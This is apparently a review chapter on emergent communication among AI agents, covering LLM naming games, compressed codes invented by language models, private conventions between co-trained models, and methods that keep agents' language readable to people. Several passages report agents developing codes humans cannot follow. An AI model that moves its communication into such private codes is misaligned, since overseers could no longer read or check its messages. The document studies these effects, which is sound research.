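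A population may amplify a preference its members share rather than just average it. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied the naming game with two words at a time. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate populations too large to run directly. The larger the population, the more often the same word won. In one example with GPT-4o, that word's share of the runs rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the population grew. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

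Small populations can settle on either word because a few chance early matches spread quickly. In large populations, these chance effects average out, as the formula predicts, and the model's systematic tendencies determine which word prevails. Repeated interaction can then turn a slight shared tendency into a universal habit.

Testing one copy of the model would not reliably reveal that habit. For one pair of words, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but populations of six or more tended to choose the other. The four models started with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but two models' populations settled on "her" and the other two on "his".

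*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that such results don't fit easily with the idea that a convention could have turned out differently. In a large enough population, the same word wins every time. But a code that the model's biases make inevitable can be as foreign to a person trying to read the agents' messages as one that emerged by chance.

### Whether regular languages are easier for people

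Pressure to be easy to learn might still lead a population of agents towards a language people could pick up, if the same kind of language is easy for both people and networks. Raviv and colleagues found that larger groups of people create more regular languages, and people find regular languages easier to learn. Neural networks also do better with regular languages. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2023) compared languages that varied in how systematically they built words from meaningful parts. Networks exposed to the more systematic languages applied them more consistently to new items, agreed more with one another and behaved more like human learners. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), networks also learned such languages in fewer steps in almost every comparison.

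Networks can communicate without the regularity that people look for in a language. The review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) describes experiments in which every language built from recognisable parts worked well for new objects, but so did languages that were not built this way.

*Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not* (Perkins, 2021) explains how this can happen. Perkins began with a simple code that joined a word for each property, so that "redcir" meant a red circle. Other codes disguised the same information by a fixed rule. One shuffled the letters of every message into the same new order, so that "redcir" could become "crreid" and "grntri", a green triangle, would then become "tgirrn". The code is still regular, because every message about a red shape has the letters of "red" in the second, fourth and sixth places.

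Standard networks learned shuffled codes about as quickly as plain ones, taking between 0.9 and 1.12 times as many steps. People learned some of the messages in an online game and then had to write the codes for three combinations they had not seen. They got only 20% right with the shuffled code and 2% to 4% with two more complicated disguises, but 70% when the words stayed whole and only their order varied according to a rule.

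Even that success depended on English. When Perkins replaced the abbreviations with random two-letter words, people did badly with every code, including the plain one. They may have needed more time, since this was a short online task and Raviv and colleagues' participants mastered unfamiliar words over several hours. Still, the result shows that a regular code that is very easy for a network can be very hard for a person, so a high structure score or a fast-learning newcomer does not establish that people could follow the code.

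In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and a language model could develop a language together. Players first learned nonsense labels such as "watopo" for 15 of 27 pictures, which differed in shape, colour and number. They then took turns describing a picture for their partner to pick out from four. The study included 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of a person and Llama 3, and 15 simulations with two copies of Llama. The model's weights stayed fixed, and it learned from a list of labels in its prompt.

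Human pairs improved from 52% to 80% over four rounds. Mixed pairs reached 66%, above the 25% expected from guessing but below the other two groups. Across all groups, success was higher when similar pictures had similar labels, which supports the view that regularity helps both people and models.

The languages still differed. Pairs of models often reused one label for several pictures, so only 62% of their labels were unique, compared with 84% for human pairs. Their labels were also longer and less varied. The mixed pairs' languages resembled the human ones more closely, which suggests that the model adapted to the person more than the person adapted to the model.

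This experiment does not show that people can learn a code that models have developed by themselves. Each mixed pair began with the same labels and changed them together, so the person was present for every change. Someone who joins a population of trained agents has to learn the changes after they have happened.

### Codes that language models invent to save words

Carmeli and colleagues gave that harder task to fifteen people, who read GPT-4o's one-word descriptions of the flags without seeing its invented vocabulary. They chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 71% for the other copy of GPT-4o. With plain English, people had scored 85%.

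Brevity explains part of the fall from 85% to 43%, since the English descriptions could have up to five words. In a separate test with flags, pairs of GPT-4o agents fell from 94% to 78% when they were limited to one English word instead of five. People also did much better than the 10% expected from chance, probably because many of the invented words combined familiar ones, such as GPT-4o's "Snowswoop" and "Oranbath" for photographs. An invented code can therefore be partly readable to people and still be easier for the model.

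In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) studied a longer task. One agent could see the symptoms of a fictional alien, and another had the instructions for treating them. The instructions changed every round, so the agents had to keep communicating. Each character used one second of a time budget that was either generous (2,000 seconds) or tight (150 seconds). In some runs, the agents could also discuss their language between rounds without using the budget.

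GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 kept to English when they had a generous budget, but developed compressed codes when they had a tight budget and time for discussion. The average perplexity of their messages under GPT-2, an older English language model, was about 1,700 with a tight budget and discussion, compared with 320 with a generous budget and no discussion. The codes were regular enough for agents to produce and understand combinations they had never used. New agents learned the codes by watching exchanges, without seeing the discussions that had defined them. Even models too weak to invent a code could learn an existing one.

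Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the codes as incomprehensible to humans, but perplexity alone cannot establish that, because ordinary medical shorthand would also have high perplexity. The results do show that a language can be regular, extendable and easy for newcomers while moving further from English. Those are the qualities that larger populations and replacement are supposed to encourage.

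Pressure to be brief does not always have this effect. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) used simulated games to train a speaker based on Gemma 3, a language model that can also process images. The speaker produced four descriptions of each picture, and training favoured the shortest one that had led the simulated listener to the right picture.

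The trained speaker then described photographs to people, and each photograph appeared five times in a game. Over the game, its messages became 41% shorter and the listeners' success rose by about 15%. By the fourth repetition of a photograph, people responded 52% faster to this speaker than to a model that did not adapt. Rewarding only success produced longer messages, and rewarding only brevity made the speaker harder to understand.

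Several differences could explain why these conventions stayed readable. Training changed only the speaker, so the speaker had to adapt to a listener that kept the usage it had learned from human data. The human listeners also saw the full descriptions before the short ones and learned the right answer after every turn. In the alien game, both agents could change their usage and agree on definitions in private, and they had a much tighter budget. Readability seems to depend on whether at least one partner keeps to human usage and whether people can see a convention develop.

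### Private codes between co-trained language models

The language models in most of these experiments learned from their prompts, and Vaduguru and colleagues trained only one side. Denamganaï examined pairs in which both sides had trained together. One model in each pair explains activations and the other reconstructs them. Both start as copies of the model that produced the activations. They first learn from explanations that another language model wrote, then train together to improve the reconstruction. They therefore begin with fluent English but have an incentive to develop habits that only the two of them understand.

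To look for such habits, Denamganaï replaced the trained reader with one that had never trained with that writer. Each reader had to use the writer's explanation to pick out the true account of a conversation from similar false ones. For the pair based on Qwen2.5, the outside reader did no worse than the original. For the pair based on Gemma 3, the original reader did better when the true account appeared word for word, a sign that the two had developed a private convention. Joint training can therefore produce private codes in language models that start from English, but does not always do so.

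Even without a private code, the explanations were unreliable. They read as ordinary English, but many of their details were wrong. Denamganaï tested whether they helped a separate language model do the same task. With the explanations, the model covered 12% of the distance between uninformed guessing and a perfect score for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with at least 92% when it could read the conversation itself. Training had rewarded the writer for helping its partner reconstruct the activations, but never for ruling out similar but false accounts.

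More readers might have discouraged Gemma's private convention, but they would not have made the explanations more accurate, because every reader would have had the same goal. Denamganaï tested only single pairs, so the effect of training these models with several partners is still unknown.

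## Combining a population with human language data

Agents in a population can communicate equally well if they all swap the meanings of their words in the same way, so training favors English only if it depends partly on how people use words. Captions, translations and other examples written by people can provide that information. Such examples are expensive to collect, and games between agents are much cheaper to run, so researchers have tried combining a few thousand examples with many games.

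Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, asked whether agents should learn from human language data before or after self-play. The experiments favoured starting with the human data. Many researchers had planned to let agents invent a language through rewarded games first and teach them a human one afterwards. Lowe (2020) recalls sharing this view when the project began, in the thesis *Learning and evaluating neural network models for human-machine communication*.

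### Human examples before practice

A small game shows why the order matters. A sender has ten words for the ten values of one property, such as colour, and the receiver must recover the value from the word. As with the ball, the cup and the key, every code that gives each value its own word earns the full reward. Lowe and colleagues treated one of these codes as the human language and gave the agents examples of four of its words.

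Agents that learned the examples first kept the four words from the examples in later games and settled on a different word for each remaining value. Agents that played first invented a complete code of their own. When they later learned the examples, they corrected the four words they saw and left the rest alone, so some values had two words and the code no longer worked.

Even in the better order, the games taught agents only part of what they needed. Agents that know four of the ten words can assign the other six in 6 × 5 × … × 1 = 720 ways, all equally rewarded. Practice can teach them to use a different word for each value, but they need an example or a pattern they can extend to learn which word people use.

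Starting from a well-structured language did not help much. In a larger game, the objects had six properties with ten values each, and the target language had one word per value. Lowe and colleagues wrote fifty languages with the same structure, changing only which word meant what and the order of the properties. They trained one agent on all fifty and then on examples of the target language. To reach 95% accuracy, it needed three times as many examples as an agent that learned from fifty others, which had been trained on the examples from the start. So even a perfectly regular language invented by a population may be a poor starting point for learning English, at least with this way of retraining.

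In a game with photographs and English captions, agents that learned from captions first and only from rewards afterwards did much worse than agents that kept alternating between the two. Each period of reward training usually made receivers worse at understanding human captions, but the next period of caption training more than reversed the loss. Freezing the sender for part of the training improved results slightly further, probably because a frozen sender's language cannot drift.

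### Fifty agents merged into one

In the photograph game, the sender described a picture in at most 15 words from a vocabulary of 100, and the receiver picked it out from ten. Lowe and colleagues trained fifty sender–receiver pairs separately. Each pair started from different random weights, but all learned from the same 10,000 captions. The agents still often disagreed about the same picture. When the researchers mixed the pairs, success was uneven, and agents did slightly better with their own partners, so training on the same captions had not fully prevented private habits.

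The members of this population never practised with one another, so none of them had to adapt to more than one partner. The benefit came from merging them afterwards by distillation, in which a new receiver network, the student, learned to reproduce the outputs of all fifty. The student understood English better than a receiver from one pair, which did better than a receiver trained on captions alone. The ranking was the same with 1,000 and 10,000 captions.

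Keeping all fifty receivers and taking a majority vote worked better still, though it means running fifty networks for every message. Voting helps when the receivers make different mistakes. If three receivers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

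Merging fifty agents removes most of the individual part described earlier and keeps the common part. The common part now includes a good deal of English because the agents all learned from the same captions.

With more human data, more of the common part was English. Students from populations that began with 1,000 and 10,000 captions both understood agents from their own population that they had not met in training, but the student from the 10,000-caption population did much better with English. The agents that had seen fewer captions had developed something closer to a shared dialect.

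All these results concern receivers. As Lowe points out, a useful agent also has to produce human language, and the worst drift described so far was in what agents said.

### A population that grows during training

Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) trained both roles in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*. They argued that a fixed population loses the variety that makes it useful. The agents start out different because their initial weights are random, but with enough training they adapt to one another and can converge on the same private conventions.

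This diagnosis fits agents that keep training together better than it fits *Learning to Learn to Communicate*, the fixed-population method that Gupta and colleagues used for comparison. In that method, several populations train separately, and then another agent learns to adapt to all of them. Populations that never meet cannot converge by adapting to each other, and Lowe and colleagues' fifty separate pairs did remain different. Those differences may have been of little use, since practice with several private codes does not necessarily prepare an agent for English.

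Gupta and colleagues' own population grows as training proceeds. It begins with one sender and one receiver that have learned from 5,000 human descriptions. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It saves a copy of the current sender and receiver in a store of past agents.
2. It trains a "meta-sender" with all the stored receivers and a "meta-receiver" with all the stored senders. These meta-agents learn to adapt quickly to any of their partners (60 updates).
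3. The current sender practises with the meta-receiver and the current receiver with the meta-sender, both learning from rewards (80 updates).
4. The current sender and receiver return to the human descriptions (25 updates).

The agents from the fourth step enter the store at the start of the next round. The store holds up to 200 senders and 200 receivers. Once it is full, random replacement keeps it a fair sample of all past agents. When the meta-agents stop improving, they learn from the human descriptions one last time and become the finished agents.

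In the published procedure, only one side of a game learns at a time. The stored agents are frozen, and the meta-agents do not change while the current agents practise with them. New conventions can still develop over successive rounds, but the stored copies cannot learn them, so a meta-agent that used a new convention with every partner would do worse with some of those copies. Each copy is stored just after training on human descriptions, so these fixed partners use words roughly as humans do.

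### How the meta-agents learn to adapt

Write Jⱼ(ϑ) for the loss of a meta-sender with parameters ϑ when it plays with stored receiver *j*. This is essentially the REINFORCE loss given at the start, with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −0.1 for a wrong one, plus a small term that keeps the messages varied. The meta-sender first takes one practice step with that receiver on some of the objects:

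ϑⱼ = ϑ − α∇Jⱼ(ϑ).

Here ∇Jⱼ(ϑ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The program then measures the loss on other objects after this step, and adjusts the original parameters to lower

total loss = Σ Jⱼ(ϑ − α∇Jⱼ(ϑ)), with the sum running over the stored receivers *j*.

The meta-receiver trains on the same objective, with the stored senders as its partners. The method, model-agnostic meta-learning, therefore optimizes for a starting point from which an agent performs well with every partner after one step of practice.

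Suppose the agent has a single parameter, and its losses with two partners are ϑ² and (ϑ − 1)². The best compromise is ϑ = 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25 with each. If α is 0.25, one practice step moves the agent to 0.25 for the first partner and to 0.75 for the second, and the loss drops to 0.0625 with each. When the agent adapts quickly, differences between partners add less to its loss, which by itself would weaken the pressure towards a common code. In this method, though, the meta-agents' final training is on human descriptions, so English is the last code they adapt to.

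The practice step may have contributed little. Gupta and colleagues set α to 0.0001, and if a step that small barely changes the agent, the total is almost the same as the ordinary loss summed over all the stored partners. They did not test that simpler objective, but two simplified forms of meta-learning gave accuracy similar to the original.

### Effects on the agents' English and German

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two games. In one, the sender described a photograph in English and the receiver had to pick it out of ten. In the other, the sender read an English sentence and sent a message in German, and the receiver had to find the original sentence among 15 similar ones. They scored the messages with BLEU, which measures word overlap with human text and which Lee and colleagues also used for their translators. All the methods in the table had the same human data.

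| Training | English descriptions | German messages |
|---|---|---|
| Human data only | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| One pair, games alternating with human data | 26.1 | 21.7 |
| One pair, repeatedly imitating a copy trained on games | 25.6 | 21.6 |
| Fixed population with meta-learning | 25.4 | 21.1 |
| Population with resets to human-trained weights | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Growing population, full method | 29.3 | 25.2 |

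The fixed population did no better than a single pair in either language, so more partners were not enough to improve the messages, even with some human data and an agent trained to adapt to all the partners.

Resets made a much larger difference. This method adapts Cogswell and colleagues' replacement scheme by periodically returning some agents to the weights they had after learning from human descriptions, rather than replacing them with blank agents. In English, resets produced 4.2 of the full method's 5.1-point gain over training on human data alone. A reset agent interprets messages as English, so a partner whose language has drifted earns less reward with it. The reset also erases any private habits the agent had acquired. The agent can later pick up its partners' habits, which may be why the resets have to continue.

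The German results need more caution. All the scores in the table come from always choosing the most probable next word. When Gupta and colleagues instead made the model trained only on human data choose at random among the 40 most probable words, its score rose from 20.8 to 24.6, closing most of the gap to the full method's 25.2.

A high BLEU score also does not guarantee good sentences. The population with resets produced "A boy in a white dress sitting bed and bed and bed" for one photograph and ended a sensible description of another with "road car road car". A single pair, which had a lower average score, described the first photograph as "A boy in a white shirt eating pizza while sitting." BLEU credits the first seven words of the repetitive description because they match the human caption, and the score is an average over 1,000 descriptions.

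Two examples are too few to tell how often the sender got stuck in a loop, but most messages from the population with resets were probably not like this. A looping sender would normally continue to the 15-word limit, and this population's descriptions were on average only 58% as long as human ones. The full method's descriptions were somewhat longer, at 68%, and more varied. It described the first photograph as "A boy in a white dress holding a pizza sitting on a black couch."

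Lowe found in earlier work that word-overlap scores correlate poorly with people's judgements of chatbot replies. The problem may be smaller for describing photographs, where there are fewer good answers than in open conversation. But a description can resemble a human one and still mislead a listener, as Lazaridou and colleagues showed with captions written by people.

### Games with people

Gupta and colleagues had 45 students play with the agents. For each method, the sender described 1,000 photographs to human receivers, and the receiver tried to identify photographs from 400 human descriptions. Another 400 games between two people provided a benchmark. For the German game, they used 100 messages in each direction.

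The full method did better than every other method in both games and both roles, but worse than pairs of people. The study is therefore one of the few in which training with a population improved communication with human partners. Agarwal and colleagues' raters, by comparison, only read finished transcripts.

The players did not know whether their partner was a person or an agent, and they never played two games in a row with the same agent. If an agent had consistently called cats "onions" (Gupta and colleagues' example), the players would have had little chance to learn the habit. This makes the test stricter than Vaduguru and colleagues' repeated games, in which people could watch a shorthand develop, and closer to what a new customer would face.

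The test of the receivers was easier than it may appear. The researchers first tried each human description on five other people and kept it only if at least four of the five games had the same result. They also filtered the descriptions by BLEU score against the original caption, with a threshold of 30. The best trained sender averaged 29.3 on the same scale, so the filter apparently kept only human descriptions that were close to the captions in the data set. The receivers had trained on such captions and might have understood less of what the students would ordinarily have written.

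### Which parts of the method mattered

Gupta and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the procedure and measured success in the photograph game:

- When new members practised with a randomly chosen stored agent instead of a meta-agent, accuracy fell. Training also became less stable.
- When the meta-agents started from scratch in every round, accuracy fell further. They seem to benefit from what they learned with earlier partners.
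- When the researchers replaced the separate return to human data with a penalty for moving away from a human-trained model, accuracy was close to that of the full method.

The last result suggests that how the human data enters training matters little, as long as something keeps moving the agents back toward human language. However, all these tests measured how well the agents understood each other, which is weak evidence of how good their English was. No variant kept the growing population but removed the returns to human data, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

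The evidence that the population became more varied is also indirect. As the store grew, the meta-receiver's accuracy varied more across stored senders, with a wider gap between the best and worst. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as growing diversity, but the same pattern would appear if the senders all spoke in a similar way and some were worse at describing pictures. Telling the two apart would require comparing the senders' messages.

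The cross-play results are stronger. The researchers ran the full method five times and tested every meta-sender with every meta-receiver. Agents trained this way did best with partners from their own run, but their accuracy barely fell with partners from other runs. Agents trained with the fixed-population method also did well with their own partners, but their results with other partners were uneven. The full method therefore produced agents that did not depend on a code private to one population.

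That does not by itself show that the common language is English. All five runs used the same human data, network design and image-recognition network, so they could have acquired the same odd habits. The games with people make shared odd habits unlikely to be the main explanation.

The gain from playing games with a population also carried over to photographs from another collection, Flickr8k, although the two agents in each test had trained together. Agents trained with the full method on the original photographs reached 70.2% accuracy on Flickr8k, compared with 59.7% for agents trained only on human data and 65.3% for agents that had learned from Flickr8k's own captions without any games. Agents trained with the full method and Flickr8k's captions reached 78.9%.

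### The highest accuracy without any English

A supplementary experiment shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of how closely agents' language resembles human language. Gupta and colleagues repeated the photograph game with 2,000 human descriptions instead of 5,000. The most accurate pair of agents had learned from rewards alone, without seeing any human descriptions, but their BLEU score was close to zero.

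With 5,000 descriptions, the full method came first. The agents without human data had the same training in both cases, so the ranking must have changed mainly because the other agents improved. Gupta and colleagues infer that above some threshold amount of human data, agents trained with it also play better than agents trained without it. Two amounts of data are too few to locate such a threshold, which would presumably depend on the game.

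A developer who ranked these systems by how often the agents succeeded together would have picked the best one for people when there were 5,000 descriptions and the worst one when there were 2,000, though nothing else changed. Testing with human partners, or at least with human text, avoids that mistake.

Readable language and reward may also conflict. For single language models, Sullivan and Koller prove that any fixed limit on drift also limits the highest expected reward a model can reach. As evidence, they cite the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its written reasoning. A penalty for mixing made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance.

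The 5,000-description result is compatible with this theorem, which concerns the best possible model. Training may never find that model, and agents that invent a language from scratch often settle on a mediocre one, so human examples can raise the reward in practice while lowering the theoretical maximum. The theorem also counts a change in the final answers as drift, so a model that becomes more accurate than people has drifted even if its reasoning reads exactly as before. Sullivan and Koller do not establish how much reward a model must lose to be readable, and for some tasks it may be very little.

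### Larger vocabularies and longer conversations

Both photograph games had a vocabulary of only 100 words. Agents therefore had fewer words to reassign than in ordinary English, but the small vocabulary also made the remaining words vague. One of Gupta and colleagues' senders described a bear as a black dog, and they suspect that objects missing from the vocabulary confuse the sender. A few thousand captions can illustrate each of 100 words many times, but if the vocabulary had tens of thousands of words, most would appear rarely or never, and agents could change their meanings without contradicting any example.

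Each game also consisted of a single message, so the receiver could not ask what the sender meant, and neither agent could recognise its partner from earlier turns. Agents may be able to do both in a real dialogue, so returning regularly to human data might matter more there than in these games.

Some evidence comes from a longer game, though it involves moves rather than sentences. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) built stand-ins for human players of Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate by giving each other hints. The agents first learned to copy human play, then improved through reinforcement learning that penalized them for straying far from it. In three-player games, the share ending with a score of zero fell from 70.92% to 0.27%. Agents with different designs and different penalties also played consistently well together. Staying close to human conventions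 apparently kept them compatible, even though they were not trained as a population.

Large language models have already learned most of their vocabulary from human text, which removes one of these limits. Lowe wrote in 2020 that it was unclear how much practice between agents would add for such models. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) applies a similar combination to these models. A model sets itself problems and learns from solving them, while a small amount of human supervision is meant to prevent drift and a loss of variety. Gupta and colleagues set out to solve the same two problems with a population of partners, whereas here the model practises with itself.

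## Making training partners deliberately different

Researchers studying cooperative games have found ways to create variety among training partners instead of relying on random starting weights. Their agents mostly move, cook or play cards, so a convention may be a route through a kitchen rather than a word. But the researchers often tested their trained agents with people, which few of the language experiments did.

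### Learning to cook with a model of a person

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and deliver it, and both receive the same reward. Agents can form arbitrary habits in this game, as they can with words. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the cooks can walk clockwise or anticlockwise, and either direction works if both choose the same one.

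The researchers compared three kinds of agent. One trained with itself. Another trained in a population whose members played each other, with variants of the best agents regularly replacing the worst. The third trained with itself at first, then gradually moved to training with a partner that imitated people. This partner had learned from recordings of people playing together, about eight games for each kitchen.

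Sixty people then played with the agents. Those paired with the agent trained with a human model scored significantly higher than those paired with either of the other agents. Pairs with that agent scored highest in three of the five kitchens and about the same as pairs with the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

Training with a population did not solve the problem. Like the self-play agents, the population's agents usually acted as if everyone would walk in one direction around the ring-shaped kitchen, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model could lead or follow. The human model was crude and sometimes got stuck, but it made some of the choices that people make.

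Carroll and colleagues also explain why self-play can produce excellent chess players but poor cooperative partners. An opponent's unexpected mistake helps the agent in a competitive game, but an unexpected move by its partner in a cooperative game can hurt both players.

### Averaging over relabellings of the game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a way to create variety with a single partner. "Zero-shot coordination" means working with a stranger without practising together or agreeing on anything beforehand.

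"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" uses a game with ten levers to show how agents that coordinate well with their training partners can fail with strangers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and earn nothing unless they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1.0 every time. Two such agents from different training runs pick the same lever only one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. Strangers do best with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out.

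Self-play cannot find this solution because it maximises J(π₁, π₂), the reward of two agents that can agree on any lever. Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, maximises

average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), with φ drawn at random from the game's symmetries.

A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Here, φ can shuffle the nine equal levers but cannot move the tenth. Suppose an agent chooses the 0.9 lever with probability *q* and otherwise chooses a favourite among the nine. After the shuffle, its partner's favourite is the same lever only one time in nine, so the average reward is

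0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9.

The expected score is 0.11 when *q* = 0, 0.25 when *q* = 0.5 and 0.9 when *q* = 1, so training leads the agents to choose the 0.9 lever. In practice, the program gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every game. Over many games, one partner then behaves like a population whose members have made each arbitrary choice in every possible way.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints about colour or number. A perfect score is 25. Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, so the five colours can be relabelled in 120 ways. Some agents were also trained to predict whether their own cards were playable.

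| Training | Score with training partner | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Private conventions can fail completely with a new partner, as the first row shows. One self-play agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

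Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents from other runs that differed only in their random starts, so a good cross-play score did not make it a good partner for people.

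Hu and colleagues trained two ordinary populations of four agents each, pairing the agents at random. Agents scored about 23.4 with partners from their own population and about 20 with partners from the other. The second score was this high mainly because agents seldom gave colour hints, which each population used in its own way. The researchers judged both populations hard for people to play with.

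Other-Play does not remove every private convention either. One of its agents used a hint about any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Shuffling the colours does not change that rule, so training never penalised it.

### Why words are not interchangeable levers

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries. In Hanabi it is easy to see that the colours are interchangeable, but finding all the symmetries of an arbitrary task is computationally hard. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoided the list by training a sequence of agents, each of which learns to play with the one before it. Hu and colleagues had previously trained such a sequence one agent at a time, and their agents never averaged more than 7 points with partners from other runs. Cui and colleagues trained all the agents at once and got competitive scores,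 including with a stand-in for a human player.

With language, even a complete list of symmetries would not be enough. Suppose a developer applied Other-Play to the game with the ball, the cup and the key and treated the three words as interchangeable. The program would shuffle the partner's code in every game, so the receiver would be right a third of the time whatever the sender said. For two agents that have never used a language, this is the correct result, because nothing distinguishes one code from the other five.

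If a partner keeps to English, swapping "ball" and "cup" lowers the reward, so the swap is no longer a symmetry. Human usage distinguishes one code from the others, much as the lower reward distinguishes one lever. A developer who shuffled the words anyway would train the agent to ignore their English meanings.

People often coordinate using associations they expect others to share, which economists call focal points. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York may both go to the same landmark without agreeing to beforehand. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude such associations from the problem they study, but a dialogue agent relies mainly on them.

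Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, built some of these associations into the messages. Agents usually send symbols that are all equally different from one another, so any two can be swapped. They gave each symbol a position in a continuous space, as language models do with words, so that related symbols could lie close together. Swapping "dolphin" and "onion" would then place "dolphin" near the vegetable words. With English word positions and a small set of examples, agents responded appropriately to English phrases they had never seen. People also understood the agents' unlabelled messages better than ordinary symbols.

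### Frozen partners at several levels of skill

The best-known way to create varied partners is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 agents separately in Overcooked, each with itself. They saved three versions of each: the untrained network, the version that had reached half its final reward, and the finished agent. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent with partners drawn from them at random. Its objective was

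average of J(π, πᵢ,ₖ) over agents *i* = 1, …, 32 and versions *k* = 1, 2, 3.

Frozen partners cannot learn the new agent's habits, so the new agent has to adapt to theirs. Separately trained agents make different arbitrary choices, and their earlier versions are slow or clumsy in ways that the finished agents are not.

The researchers tested which kind of variety mattered by removing the earlier versions and by varying the design of the partners' networks. The table shows the average number of soups delivered with partners the agent had not trained with.

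| Partners in training | With a model of human play | With skilled agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Finished agents and earlier versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Earlier versions and varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Thirty-two random starts alone therefore provided little variety. Adding the earlier versions more than doubled the score with the model of human play and required no extra partner training.

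In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a co-adapting population or with a human model. The players also preferred it. Like people, it used both cooking pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one. The human model had learned from only half of five recorded games per kitchen, so better human data might have reversed its comparison with Fictitious Co-Play.

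The method would work somewhat differently for dialogue. The earliest version of a dialogue agent built on a language model speaks the best English, whereas an untrained cooking agent has no skill at all. Because later versions may have drifted, freezing early ones as partners should help preserve human usage, as the stored agents probably did in Gupta and colleagues' growing population. If every agent were trained from scratch, however, the early versions would produce only noise.

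### Partners rewarded for being incompatible

Separate training runs can still produce much the same partner. If nine pairs in the lever game each settle at random on one of the nine better levers, the pairs cover only about six of those levers on average. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of partners.

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, reward new partners for differing from earlier ones. Their method, CoMeDi, adds partners one at a time. Each new partner tries to do well with itself and badly with those already in the pool:

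objective of new partner = score with itself − α × score with earlier partners,

where α sets how much incompatibility counts. In the lever game, the second partner gains by avoiding the first one's lever, the third by avoiding both, and so on, so nine partners would cover all nine better levers.

A partner can also exploit this objective by sabotage. It might recognise from the first few moves that it is playing with a stranger and then block the pot, which would lower their score without the partner having found a new way to cook. Sarkar and colleagues discourage this by starting some training games from positions produced by a mixture of the partner's own team and strangers. The partner earns its reward by cooperating from these positions, so it would lose reward if it stopped helping whenever a position looked unfamiliar.

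The researchers tested four kinds of agent with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the CoMeDi agent beat people's average score with an expert human partner, and the evidence was modest (p = 0.045). In 47% of 5,000 situations from people's games with that agent, one of the trained conventions was more likely than all the others combined. In the rest, no single convention stood out, so people did not simply act like one of the agent's training partners.

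Training partners can be diverse and still leave out some of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a cooking game with onions and tomatoes. Onion soup earned the most reward, so the partners of a Fictitious Co-Play agent had learned different ways to make it, and none preferred to make anything else. When a person wanted to cook tomato soup, the agent kept adding onions and produced worthless mixtures.

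The danger is greater when partners communicate in words. If the first partner in the pool speaks English, the objective above rewards every later partner for being unintelligible to it. Almost all possible codes are private, so a pool built this way would train an agent to handle many codes that no person uses. A dialogue agent's partners need to differ as people do, for example in knowledge, patience or phrasing, while still using words with their ordinary meanings. Developers of user simulators try to do this by giving each simulator a persona.

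### Shuffled and costly messages

Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, varied the channel between the agents. In their game, a teacher and a student see three items one after another, and the teacher sends one of five symbols for each. Then the teacher alone sees one of the items and sends a symbol, and the student has to name the item.

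The opening demonstration gives strangers a chance to agree on a code. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not use this chance, because they had already fixed a code in their weights. They scored 100% when paired with themselves but only 39% with strangers, where guessing would score 33%.

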